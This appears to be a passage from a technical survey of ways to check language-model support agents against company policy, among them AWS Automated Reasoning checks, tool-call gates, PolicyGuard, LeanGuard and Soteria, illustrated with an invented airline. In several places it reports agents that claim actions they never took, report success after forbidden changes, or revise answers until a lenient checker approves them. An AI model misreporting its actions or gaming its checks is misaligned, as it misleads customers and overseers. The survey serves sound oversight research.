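AWS also advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees". These guarantees cover the solver's step and hold only if the language models have translated the policy and the answer correctly. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that the translation of an answer may contain errors, and advises developers to check the translation first when a test fails.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, list typical mistakes that models make when translating text into logic: they drop a negation, leave out a premise, confuse "all" with "some", or add a clause that isn't in the text. A sentence can also have more than one correct translation. For example, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same book. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in datasets of such translations had more than one legitimate reading.

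When several models translate an answer into logic, differences between their translations expose mistakes, but a mistake they all make gets a confidence score of 1. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check a translation by turning the logic back into English, formalizing that English again and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas legal codes. Clark and Katz object that translating back and forth can preserve an error from the first translation. If a model turns "within 24 hours of booking" into a rule about departure, the English version will also refer to departure, and the second formal version will match the first.

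Their own method, FOL-Proof, derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar, without a language model. It accepts a translation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of those readings, and it abstains if the grammar can't handle the sentence. On reasoning problems where FOL-Proof had accepted the translations, every answer was right. But its logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't check the park's prices or the airline's 24 hours.

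### Revising rejected answers

ARc rejects many valid answers, so its usefulness depends partly on what happens to them next. Bayless and colleagues had a language model answer questions about the policies of six businesses and revise each rejected answer using ARc's findings. The share of answers ARc approved rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after three rounds of revision. The later version of the paper reports a rise from 9% to 46%.

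Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the model could use the solver's two examples to find the missing condition. For example, "You can cancel for a full refund" could become "You can cancel for a full refund if you booked less than 24 hours ago". An and colleagues report that 69% of Satisfiable answers and 83% of Invalid answers became Valid within five rounds, but only 25% of ambiguous answers and no Impossible answers did. Correcting the policy model usually worked better than correcting the answer when the answer was ambiguous or had no translation.

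These figures count the revised answers that ARc itself classified as valid, so they don't show how many were right. On the dataset of 522 examples, Bayless and colleagues also had other verifiers check the revised answers. The number of answers ARc approved rose from 55 to 123 after ten rounds, and by the reported rates, the unanimous judges rejected about 53 of the 123. Many of those rejections were probably mistakes, since the judges reject most valid answers too.

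Revision worked much worse with a lenient checker. When a single Claude judge provided the feedback, it approved 99.8% of the answers after ten rounds, including answers to all 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source. ARc approved an answer to only one of those 14. A model that keeps revising until a checker approves its answer will arrive at errors the checker misses, so a strict checker has an advantage here.

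### What the service leaves to the developer

A Valid finding applies only to the claims that ARc could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, ARc may approve the statement.

The same gap could let an invented claim from the airline's agent through. Suppose the agent tells a customer who booked two hours ago that she can cancel for a full refund and will have the money within five days. ARc can prove the first claim. It has no variable for payment times, so it lists the second as untranslated and adds a NoTranslations finding. AWS uses the worst finding as the answer's overall result, but its ranking of findings doesn't include NoTranslations. A developer who checks only the overall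 result could therefore see Valid and send the customer the invented five-day promise. AWS advises treating untranslated text as a warning.

ARc also doesn't detect off-topic replies or attempts to manipulate the agent, and it works only in English. It can check only a complete response, and a check with three translations takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait in a live chat. Large policies are hard to vet. Bayless and colleagues formalized a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. AWS recommends a separate policy for each subject and limits a source document to 50,000 characters.

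Unlike Amazon's word filters and denied topics, ARc never blocks anything. It returns its findings to the application, and developers have to write the code that acts on them by sending the reply, having a model rewrite it, asking the customer for a missing detail or calling in a colleague. Without that code, an Invalid finding doesn't change what the customer reads. Checking what the agent says also doesn't stop it from ordering a refund through a tool call.

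## Checking what an agent does against a company policy

If the airline's agent wrongly promises a refund, a check can still stop the message, or an employee can correct it afterwards. But if the agent orders the refund with a tool call, the money goes out regardless of how the reply is worded. The mistake can also be hard to notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an airline agent and found that 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error.

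### Tools that carry out forbidden calls

Reddy and colleagues trace these failures to "policy-permissive" tools, which carry out any well-formed call. For example, a cancellation tool that receives a valid reservation number sets the reservation's status to "cancelled" even if the fare rules forbid it. The rules exist only in the agent's prompt, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change. When the model misses one, the tool still returns a success message, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well.

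A self-enforcing tool checks the company's rule before it acts. For example, a shop's cancellation tool can check that an order is still pending and, if it isn't, return an error to the agent without changing anything. Building the rules into the tools is the simplest remedy, but a company may be unable to do this if, for instance, its staff use the same booking system to make exceptions.

### tau2-bench and repeated success

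Much of the research on checking actions uses tau2-bench, a set of customer service tasks that Victor Barres and colleagues released in 2025. In each task, a language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it must either make the right changes or refuse. There are 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. The agent should refuse in 24 of the airline tasks and make changes in the other 26. A run succeeds if the final database is correct and the agent's messages meet the task's stated conditions.

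The benchmark also measures how reliably an agent succeeds. Its pass^k score estimates the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the task's score is

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k),

which is the number of ways to pick k successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. The benchmark then averages the scores over all tasks. A task that succeeded in three of four runs scores 0.75 for pass^1, 0.5 for pass^2 and 0 for pass^4. When Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, ran GPT 5.4 four times on each airline task, 64% of the runs succeeded, but only 46% of the tasks succeeded every time.

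Because the score depends mainly on the final state, an agent can pass after skipping a required step. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined successful runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes included a violation, such as misstating the policy or claiming an action the agent hadn't taken. These figures are rough because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models, but they suggest that a benchmark success is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears.

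### What decides a rule

The kind of check that can enforce a rule depends on the information needed to tell whether a call breaks it. These examples come from tests on the airline tasks.

| What decides the rule | Example | What the check must read |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | A reservation can have at most five passengers | The proposed call |
| The database | Customers can't change flights on a basic economy ticket | The call and the reservation |
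| The order of steps | The agent must look up a record before changing it | The log of earlier calls |
| The dialogue | The customer must agree to the listed details before any change | The conversation |

Some rules depend on both database records and what the customer says. In tau2-bench, a customer can cancel a flight if she booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled it, she is flying business class, or her insurance covers her reason for cancelling. The database shows whether the first three conditions hold, but only the customer can give her reason.

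Kang and colleagues manually identified 43 requirements in the airline policy. They classed 14 as decidable from the call's arguments alone and the other 29, about two-thirds, as "process-level", because these depend on the dialogue or on information the agent must first look up. This division understates what code can check, since code can also look up records. They labelled 10 of the 29 as depending only on such information, so 19 of the 43 requirements (44%) need the dialogue.

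The share of rules checked by code varies with the policy. In a different flight-booking test, *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used code to check 16 of 20 rules. During training, it used a language model to help judge the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed.

### A gate for the airline's refunds

A gate can be written as a short function of the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database. It reads data but never changes it. For the invented airline, a gate on refunds for non-refundable tickets could look like this:

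```
function cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool is not "cancel_for_refund":
        return ALLOW
    booking = db.bookings[args.booking_id]
    if not booking.non_refundable:
        return ALLOW
    if db.current_time - booking.booked_at <= 24 hours:
        return ALLOW
    if db.flights[booking.flight_id].cancelled_by_airline:
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT("More than 24 hours since booking, and the
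                   flight is operating. No refund is due.")
```

The customer in the running example booked three days ago and her flight is operating, so the gate rejects the refund call. The agent gets the rejection message instead of the tool's result, and can then explain the rule to her or look for something else it is allowed to do. If she insists that she booked this morning, the gate still rejects the call because it takes the booking time from the database.

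The gate also reproduces any gap in the written rule. Suppose a passenger books in the morning, flies at noon and asks for a refund in the evening. She is still within 24 hours of booking, so this gate would approve the refund. The policy in tau2-bench prevents this with a separate rule against cancelling once the passenger has flown any part of the trip.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the gate itself fails, for example because a record is missing. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed so that a bug in a gate can't block legitimate work. An airline would probably prefer to reject refunds in that case, even though this would block some valid ones.

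### What four gates achieved

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline tasks and tested them on gpt-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second test with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the first test, the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

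The gates raised the agent's success rate because a forbidden change often makes a task impossible to complete correctly. On the 26 tasks where at least one gate rejected a call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat this test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model apparently still attempted forbidden changes, although the gates may have blocked some permitted calls.

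The researchers also checked how often each gate's rejections were correct. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the rejected call. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they tested but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the policy's conditions | 161 | 161 | 100% |
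| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance rules | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| The number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A gate always returns the same result for the same input, so an error in its code will block every legitimate call of that kind until someone notices.

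Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by only two points, while removing any of the others raised it by three to six. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but chance could account for much of these small differences. The evidence that the gate is accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence about its share of the gain.

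In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without gates. In another task, the agent kept repeating a call that a gate had rejected and failed all five runs. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call doesn't run, but it can't make the agent find a permitted solution.

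There are two other reasons for caution. Reddy and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to write the gates and to test them. The rejection messages may also have helped the agent by explaining the rule, and the researchers didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have achieved the same gain.

Gates added little where tools enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, another tool-calling benchmark, a gate that checked whether calls matched the available tools never rejected anything in 200 tests.

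Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, using a gate built from the same airline policy. The gate raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter agent from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter agent that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognize from free text when to act, enforcing the gate's judgment made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with no help. The gate in that test relied on a language model for its facts, so its judgment could only be as good as those facts.

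### PolicyGuard and the missing conversation

Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in two conversations. In one, the customer has agreed to the price, and in the other she has only asked what it would be. A check that reads only the call must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues propose, gives the conversation to a second language model:

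1. The software intercepts every call that would change the database. Calls that only read data go straight through.
2. The verifier receives the proposed call, the full policy, the conversation and a checklist for that tool. GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists from the policy in advance.
3. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. Its instructions tell it to trust values from tool results, and not values that the customer merely claims.
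4. It passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also tells the agent what is missing, such as an offer of insurance or the customer's confirmation.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a system by Naama Zwerdling and colleagues that turns a written policy into Python checks for each tool. ToolGuard's checks can look up records, but in this comparison they couldn't read the conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) write in a later paper, *POLICYGUIDE*, that ToolGuard can use conversation history, so it might do better with a different setup. The table gives the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

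| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 14 points because it blocked legitimate changes. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Sonnet completed 13 in all four runs without a check and five with ToolGuard. It gained only one of the tasks that required a refusal. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, but they fit Reddy and colleagues' finding that inaccurate code can cancel out the benefit of a check.

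PolicyGuard's improvement came almost entirely from refusals. With all three agents, every task that required a refusal succeeded in all four runs. The number of completed changes stayed the same for GPT 5.4 and Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet. On retail and telecom tasks, PolicyGuard raised GPT 5.4's score by less than one point.

A separate verifier also worked better than having the agent review its own call. With the same policy and checklist, self-review raised GPT 5.4's score from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% for PolicyGuard.

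To test whether the conversation mattered, Kang and colleagues removed it from a version of PolicyGuard without checklists. On tasks requiring a change, 26% of GPT 5.4's runs succeeded with the conversation, but no legitimate change passed in 104 runs without it. This result partly follows from the design, because a verifier that requires the customer's confirmation will reject everything if it has no access to the customer's messages. Even with the conversation, this version did worse than having no check, which gave a success rate of about 43%. Adding the checklists raised PolicyGuard's success rate to 44%.

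### How a model verifier goes wrong

A model acting as the verifier can misread the conversation. In one task, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", but Gemini blocked the change because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". In another, it required the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined it. Gemini completed both tasks in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but with it completed the first in only one of four runs and the second in only two.

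The verifier also approved some bad tool calls. It once accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed on the requested date, although no tool result supported this. The booking tool rejected the call because it found no such flight. If the mistake had instead broken a policy rule that the tool didn't enforce, the change would have gone through.

The checklists are another source of error. Kang and colleagues compared them with the policy and found that the checklists covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight only partly, and one not at all. The missing requirement was the ban on changing cabin class after the passenger has flown part of the trip. The verifier also gets the original policy, which limits the effect of such omissions, but it may still fail to detect them.

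PolicyGuard still worked fairly well when simulated customers lied. When the customer claimed a supervisor had already approved the request, 88% of the refusal tasks succeeded in all four runs, compared with 75% without a check. When the customer claimed to have completed the required steps earlier, the figures were 96% and 71%.

With GPT 5.4, the extra model calls added 13 seconds to the average task, and a typical passed check took 7.9 seconds. Using a smaller model as the verifier cut the check to 2.6 seconds but lowered the score from 58% to 52%, the same as ToolGuard's.

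### Guiding the agent through a procedure

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent tries to change the database, which may be too late to enforce rules about the order of steps. In telecom support, for example, the agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which phone setting to change, and then confirm it worked. The customer makes the change on her own phone, so the agent may never make a tool call for PolicyGuard to check.

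PolicyGuide, from the same researchers, turns the policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a verifier finds the first unfinished step for each open request and gives the agent instructions for what to do next. The software stores the agent's place in the graph, so the verifier doesn't have to infer it from the conversation each time. The table gives GPT 5.4's pass^4 scores.

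| Tasks | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain in telecom fits PolicyGuide's purpose, because the telecom policy has by far the most rules about order. Kang and colleagues also tested parts of PolicyGuide separately on 40 telecom tasks. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt raised its score from 25% to 32.5%. An outside verifier that used the raw policy reached 35%, and the complete system reached 67.5%. The agent therefore needed both the graph and an outside program to track its progress.

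PolicyGuide is less strict about individual calls. It intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each customer message and sends the agent a correction. If the agent ignores the correction and repeats the call, the change goes through. With GPT 5.4, 92% of the airline refusal tasks succeeded every time, compared with 100% for PolicyGuard. An airline could add a gate for refunds to prevent this. PolicyGuide also costs about 40 cents per conversation, which is a lot for routine questions.

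### Three systems with formal guarantees

FORGE, LeanGuard and Soteria enforce rules written in a formal language. Their guarantees apply to the formal rules, which may differ from what the company meant, as with the logical translation of written policies described earlier.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced others. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. A rule can block an email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, but allow one that depends only on the document. A check that reads only the email call can't make this distinction.

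An action the rules deny is guaranteed never to run, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. On the airline tasks, the average pass^4 of three agents rose from 58.0% to 67.3%. GPT-5.2 improved from 34% to 62%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started highest, fell from 76% to 68%. A typical check took less than a millisecond.

Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the conversation, such as a ban on adding checked bags that the customer didn't ask for. Kang and colleagues object that an earlier version checked these rules by searching for keywords, which can fail when a customer uses different words. The formal proof doesn't cover this search, so if it missed a customer's request for a suitcase, the system would wrongly block the bag.

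Palumbo and colleagues left out the telecom tasks because the best published success rate was already above 98%. In the PolicyGuide tests, however, GPT 5.4 succeeded in only 38% of telecom runs, so much of PolicyGuide's gain there may have come from making up for a weak starting point.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They define the meaning of their rules separately from the program that applies them, then prove that the two agree for every possible history of events. This rules out a class of bugs in the checker that ordinary testing could miss. LeanGuard also rejects a call if any information it needs is missing.

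The researchers sort forbidden calls into five kinds:

- calls that don't fit the tool, for example because an argument is missing;
- calls that conflict with the current state, such as cancelling a flight that has departed;
- calls made before a required earlier step;
- calls without authority, such as a change the customer hasn't confirmed;
- calls that the policy forbids even if the customer agrees.

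In 1,390 runs without a guard, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database. With LeanGuard, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when LeanGuard told the agent only that it had rejected the call. When LeanGuard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, task success was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

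LeanGuard can also search for a small change that makes a rejected call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. For 88 of the 252 rejections caused by wrong argument values, it found a change and proved that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded conversations, so they don't know whether the changes would have helped the agents.

The proof does not cover the customer's consent. LeanGuard is designed to get that consent through a separate confirmation screen, where the customer approves one specific action and the approval works only once. In the experiments, a language model simulated that screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

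*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's plan before the agent uses any tools. The agent writes the plan as a short program, and an automated verifier tests every path through it. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and then cancels the reservation. The verifier rejects this plan because the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown, and the agent must revise it. During the task, a monitor also checks each tool call, since the agent may depart from its plan or the verifier may have approved only part of it.

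Checking an agent's plan before it runs can catch a missing step that a gate would miss. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after saving it, a gate can allow or block the save but can't make the agent read the file afterward. Soteria's verifier rejects a plan that leaves out the read.

With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best of four alternatives. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria and another system, AgentSpec, each completed 60% of the tasks, but AgentSpec broke a rule in some of them, so only 50% counted as successes for AgentSpec. Soteria made a new plan after each customer message, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 to 80 cents.

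| System | What it guarantees | What the people who set it up must get right |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | A call that the rules deny won't run | The rules, the recorded facts and the interception of every relevant action |
| LeanGuard | The checker applies the formal rules exactly as defined | The rules, the connection to the database and the consent records |
| Soteria | A fully verified plan obeys the formal rules on every path, and the monitor blocks calls that break them | The rules and the descriptions of what each tool requires and returns |

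All three depend on people to write or review the rules. He and colleagues needed a few hours for each benchmark, and corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company would have to find the same mistakes in live use. LeanGuard and Soteria also measure violations by the same rules they enforce, so their reports of zero violations leave out any breach of a missing rule. An LLM judge that read the original policies flagged 9.7% of the unguarded Qwen runs and 6.5% of the runs with LeanGuard and its hints, although some of those flags were wrong.

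### Choosing between code and a model

Code is the better choice when the database or the tool call's arguments are enough to decide whether an action is allowed, just as it is for checking the 24-hour limit in a written reply. A correct gate runs almost instantly, and persuasion can't change its result.

A model is more useful when the rule depends on what people wrote, because customers can agree to a booking in many ways. But a model can wrongly approve a call, and PolicyGuard's perfect score on 24 refusal tasks doesn't guarantee that it would stop every forbidden call among thousands of real ones.

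A company can sometimes turn a dialogue rule into a database rule. If the airline's website has a button that confirms a specific cancellation and its price, a gate can check for the recorded click instead of interpreting a reply like "fine, go ahead then". The button adds a step for the customer, so it makes more sense for payments and cancellations than for a seat preference.

For rules that still need interpretation, the airline could use both kinds of check and run a call only if both allow it. If a persuasive customer fooled the model, the gate would still stop a refund after the deadline. But each added check also blocks some legitimate calls. These false blocks matter more with a capable agent, because it attempts fewer forbidden calls and more of its work is correct. Sonnet 4.6 lost correct work this way with ToolGuard.

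None of these action checks can make the agent's wording correct. PolicyGuard doesn't check a promise made without a tool call, and LeanGuard doesn't stop harmful text in a reply. The reply needs its own check, because the airline's gate could reject the refund while the agent still tells the customer that the money is on its way.

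## Turning scores and rule verdicts into a decision

Suppose the gate has rejected the refund, and the support check has flagged the reply that promises it. The customer is still waiting for an answer, so the airline's software has to decide what to do next.

### Choices after a check

| Choice | When it suits | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Send | The risk is low and no rule forbids the reply | "Your ticket is non-refundable." |
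| Repair | The context contains the right answer | Replace the refund promise with the 24-hour rule |
| Ask the customer | Only she knows the missing fact | Ask why she is cancelling, if her insurance covers some reasons |
| Search again | The missing document probably exists | Look for a page on payment times |
| Refuse | The agent may not give the answer to anyone | Decline to discuss an unannounced sale |
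| Hand over | The case needs judgment or authority the agent lacks | The customer disputes the recorded booking time |

A second search helps only if a missing passage caused the error. In 207 support conversations that depended on the company's knowledge base, Stoianov and colleagues gave their trained agent the correct passages instead of its own search results. The share of flagged answers fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. GPT-5.5's share fell only from 17.5% to 17.1% when it had the entire knowledge base in its prompt. Most of these errors apparently came from how the models used the text, so searching again wouldn't have fixed them.

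Some conversations should go to a person even if every claim is supported. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that hands the conversation to an employee when a customer shows signs of vulnerability or wants to end the chat. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the bank Nubank that hand over when a request falls outside their written procedures, when they can't get the necessary data, or when their confidence is low. The employee receives the whole conversation, so the customer doesn't have to start again.

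### The threshold for blocking

Let p be the probability that a reply is wrong, r the cost of blocking a good reply, and m the cost of sending a bad one. Blocking does harm only if the reply was good, so its expected cost is (1 − p)r. The expected cost of sending is pm. Blocking is cheaper when

pm > (1 − p)r, or p > r / (r + m).

If a needless block costs the airline $4 and a missed error costs $96, the airline should block any reply whose chance of being wrong is above 4 / (4 + 96), or 4%. A reply that is 95% likely to be right has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the airline should hold it back.

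The formula assumes that blocking a bad reply costs nothing. If every blocked reply goes to an employee, the airline pays for the employee's time whether the reply was good or bad. If each handover costs h, blocking is cheaper when pm > h, so the threshold becomes h / m.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested this version on 47,837 IT support tickets. Software could send each ticket to one of eight departments or leave it to a person. The penalty was 0 for a correct route, 1 for a handover and 5 for a wrong route, so a handover was the better choice when the risk of a wrong route was above 20%, or confidence was below 80%. A simple classifier based on word counts did best with a lower confidence cut-off of 60%, probably because its scores were too low. Its wrong routes fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and the average penalty per ticket fell from 0.763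 to 0.472.

The rule fails when the model's confidence scores are too high. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples in its prompt, reported a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket but was right on 45.9%. Every ticket would pass any threshold, and the average cost per ticket would be about 2.7, compared with 1 if a person handled them all.

The airline could make a less obvious version of the same mistake. If a certain kind of reply has a true risk of 10% but a score of 2%, it will be sent because its score is below the 4% threshold. Sending a hundred such replies would cost the airline $960 on average, while blocking them all would cost $360. The airline therefore needs to recalibrate the score on its own traffic before using it in the formula.

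A company that can't put a price on its errors can set a limit on its error rate instead. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses two measures: coverage, the share of questions the model answers without a person, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. The company picks the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping risk under its limit.

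### What 1,350 flags contain

Suppose the airline's agent writes 10,000 answers, and 5% of them are unsupported. A detector catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

At the airline's prices, the detector is worth using even though only 30% of its flags are right and 100 errors still reach customers. Blocking the flagged answers costs $4 for each of the 950 correct answers blocked and $96 for each of the 100 missed errors, or $13,400 in total. Sending everything would cost $48,000, and blocking everything would cost $38,000. If a missed error cost only $8, the threshold for blocking would be 33%, which is higher than the 30% risk of a flagged answer, so the airline would do better to ignore the detector.

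If employees review the flags and spend three minutes on each, 1,350 flags take about 67 hours. The formula uses a fixed r, but the cost of a needless block rises once there are more flags than the staff can handle. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem for a reviewer who gets tired, although its reviewers are language models simulating people.

Handovers can also take a disproportionate amount of staff time, because the cases left for people tend to be the hard ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns against treating an agent's success rate as the share of human work it removes. If exceptions took 40% of staff hours before the agent was introduced and now take 50% longer, they alone use 60% of the original hours.

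### Repairing unsupported claims

Software can delete a flagged claim, replace it with text from the source, or have a model rewrite it. In August 2026, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared these methods on the 916 RAGTruth answers its detector had flagged. If a rewrite failed a second check, the software tried replacing the claim with source text, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. Three models then judged the repaired answers. Some percentages in the table are calculated from the differences the study reports.

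| | No repair | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers still unsupported, by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers still unsupported, by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers still unsupported, by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion reduced unsupported answers most but kept only 64.3% of the text. Rewriting kept 80.1% and reduced them least, according to all three judges.

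Even the rewriting method deleted more than half of the flagged claims. Of 3,014 claims, it rewrote 913 acceptably, replaced 459 with source text, and deleted the other 1,642. The replacements weren't always useful either. In one restaurant overview, the source-text method replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint about the menu.

The software also edited 83.5% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. Some of these edits probably corrected errors the annotators had missed, but others must have resulted from the verifier's many false alarms. The researchers didn't ask people which repaired answers they preferred, so the results don't show which method a company should use.

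Deletion would reduce the airline's reply to "Your ticket is non-refundable", which is true but doesn't help a customer who wants to know her options. A rewrite could add that the 24 hours have passed, but it would have to drop the five-day claim. It seems sensible to rewrite claims that the context contradicts and delete those it doesn't mention.

Deleting text can also create an error. If a check wrongly flags "but only within 24 hours of booking" and the software removes it, a correct answer becomes a false promise. The software should check the whole repaired answer again with a strict checker. The revision tests with ARc showed that a lenient one ends up approving almost anything.

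Repairing an answer can make it less helpful, even when it still reads fluently. When Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check and revise its own drafts, the share of responses that met the customer's need fell from 86.0% to 82.9%.

### Combining support checks and rule checks

Each kind of check misses errors that another can catch.

| Error | Support check | Rule check on wording | Gate on actions |
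|---|---|---|---|
| "You can still cancel for a full refund", three days after booking | Flags it | Flags it | Rejects the refund call, if the agent makes one |
| "The money will reach your card within five days" | Flags it | Misses it, unless a rule covers payment times | Has no call to check |
| "You have 48 hours to cancel", from last year's rules | Passes it | Flags it, if it uses the current policy | Rejects a refund call after 24 hours |
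| The agent cancels a ticket the customer had only asked about, then reports this truthfully | Passes the report | Passes the report | Rejects the call, if it requires a recorded confirmation |
| "I've cancelled your ticket", when the agent made no such call | Flags it, if it can read the log of calls | Misses it | Has no call to check |

*Beyond Final Answers* counts the last case as a hallucination because the agent claims to have completed a step that its record doesn't contain. The support check can catch this only if it has the log of tool calls, including rejected ones. With the log, it can also stop the agent from saying that the money is on its way after the gate has rejected the refund.

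A practical order is to run the gate before each action, then run the rule and support checks on the finished reply. A clear violation should block the reply whatever the other scores are, so the airline shouldn't average the checks' results. Suppose a reply scores 0.95 on each of support, relevance, completeness and tone, but 0 on policy because it announces the secret sale. Its average of 0.76 would pass a threshold of 0.75. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* allows a single violation to block a reply by giving each check its own action on a pass and on a fail, such as continuing to the next check, blocking, or sending a set message.

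A veto makes sense only for a check that is rarely wrong. An LLM judge's verdict on a vague rule is uncertain evidence, so it needs its own threshold, based on how serious it would be to break that rule.

More checks also mean more false blocks. If two independent checks each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of good answers, blocking an answer when either check flags it catches 96% of errors but also stops 19% of good answers.

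*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off at Uber. The guardrail uses a list of permitted purposes to check whether messages stay within an agent's job. Adding a list of forbidden purposes lowered the share of bad messages approved from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of good messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. The paper concludes that the list of permitted purposes works best alone.

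That conclusion depends on the costs and on how common bad messages are. If 5% of 10,000 messages were bad, the second list would stop about 14 more bad messages and block about 435 more good ones. Adding the list would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost at least 32 times as much as a needless block. At the airline's prices, a missed error costs 24 times as much, so the airline would leave the list out.

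### Checks that fail together

The 96% figure holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If both use the same model, the second may miss most of the errors that the first missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or base architecture, or were more accurate.

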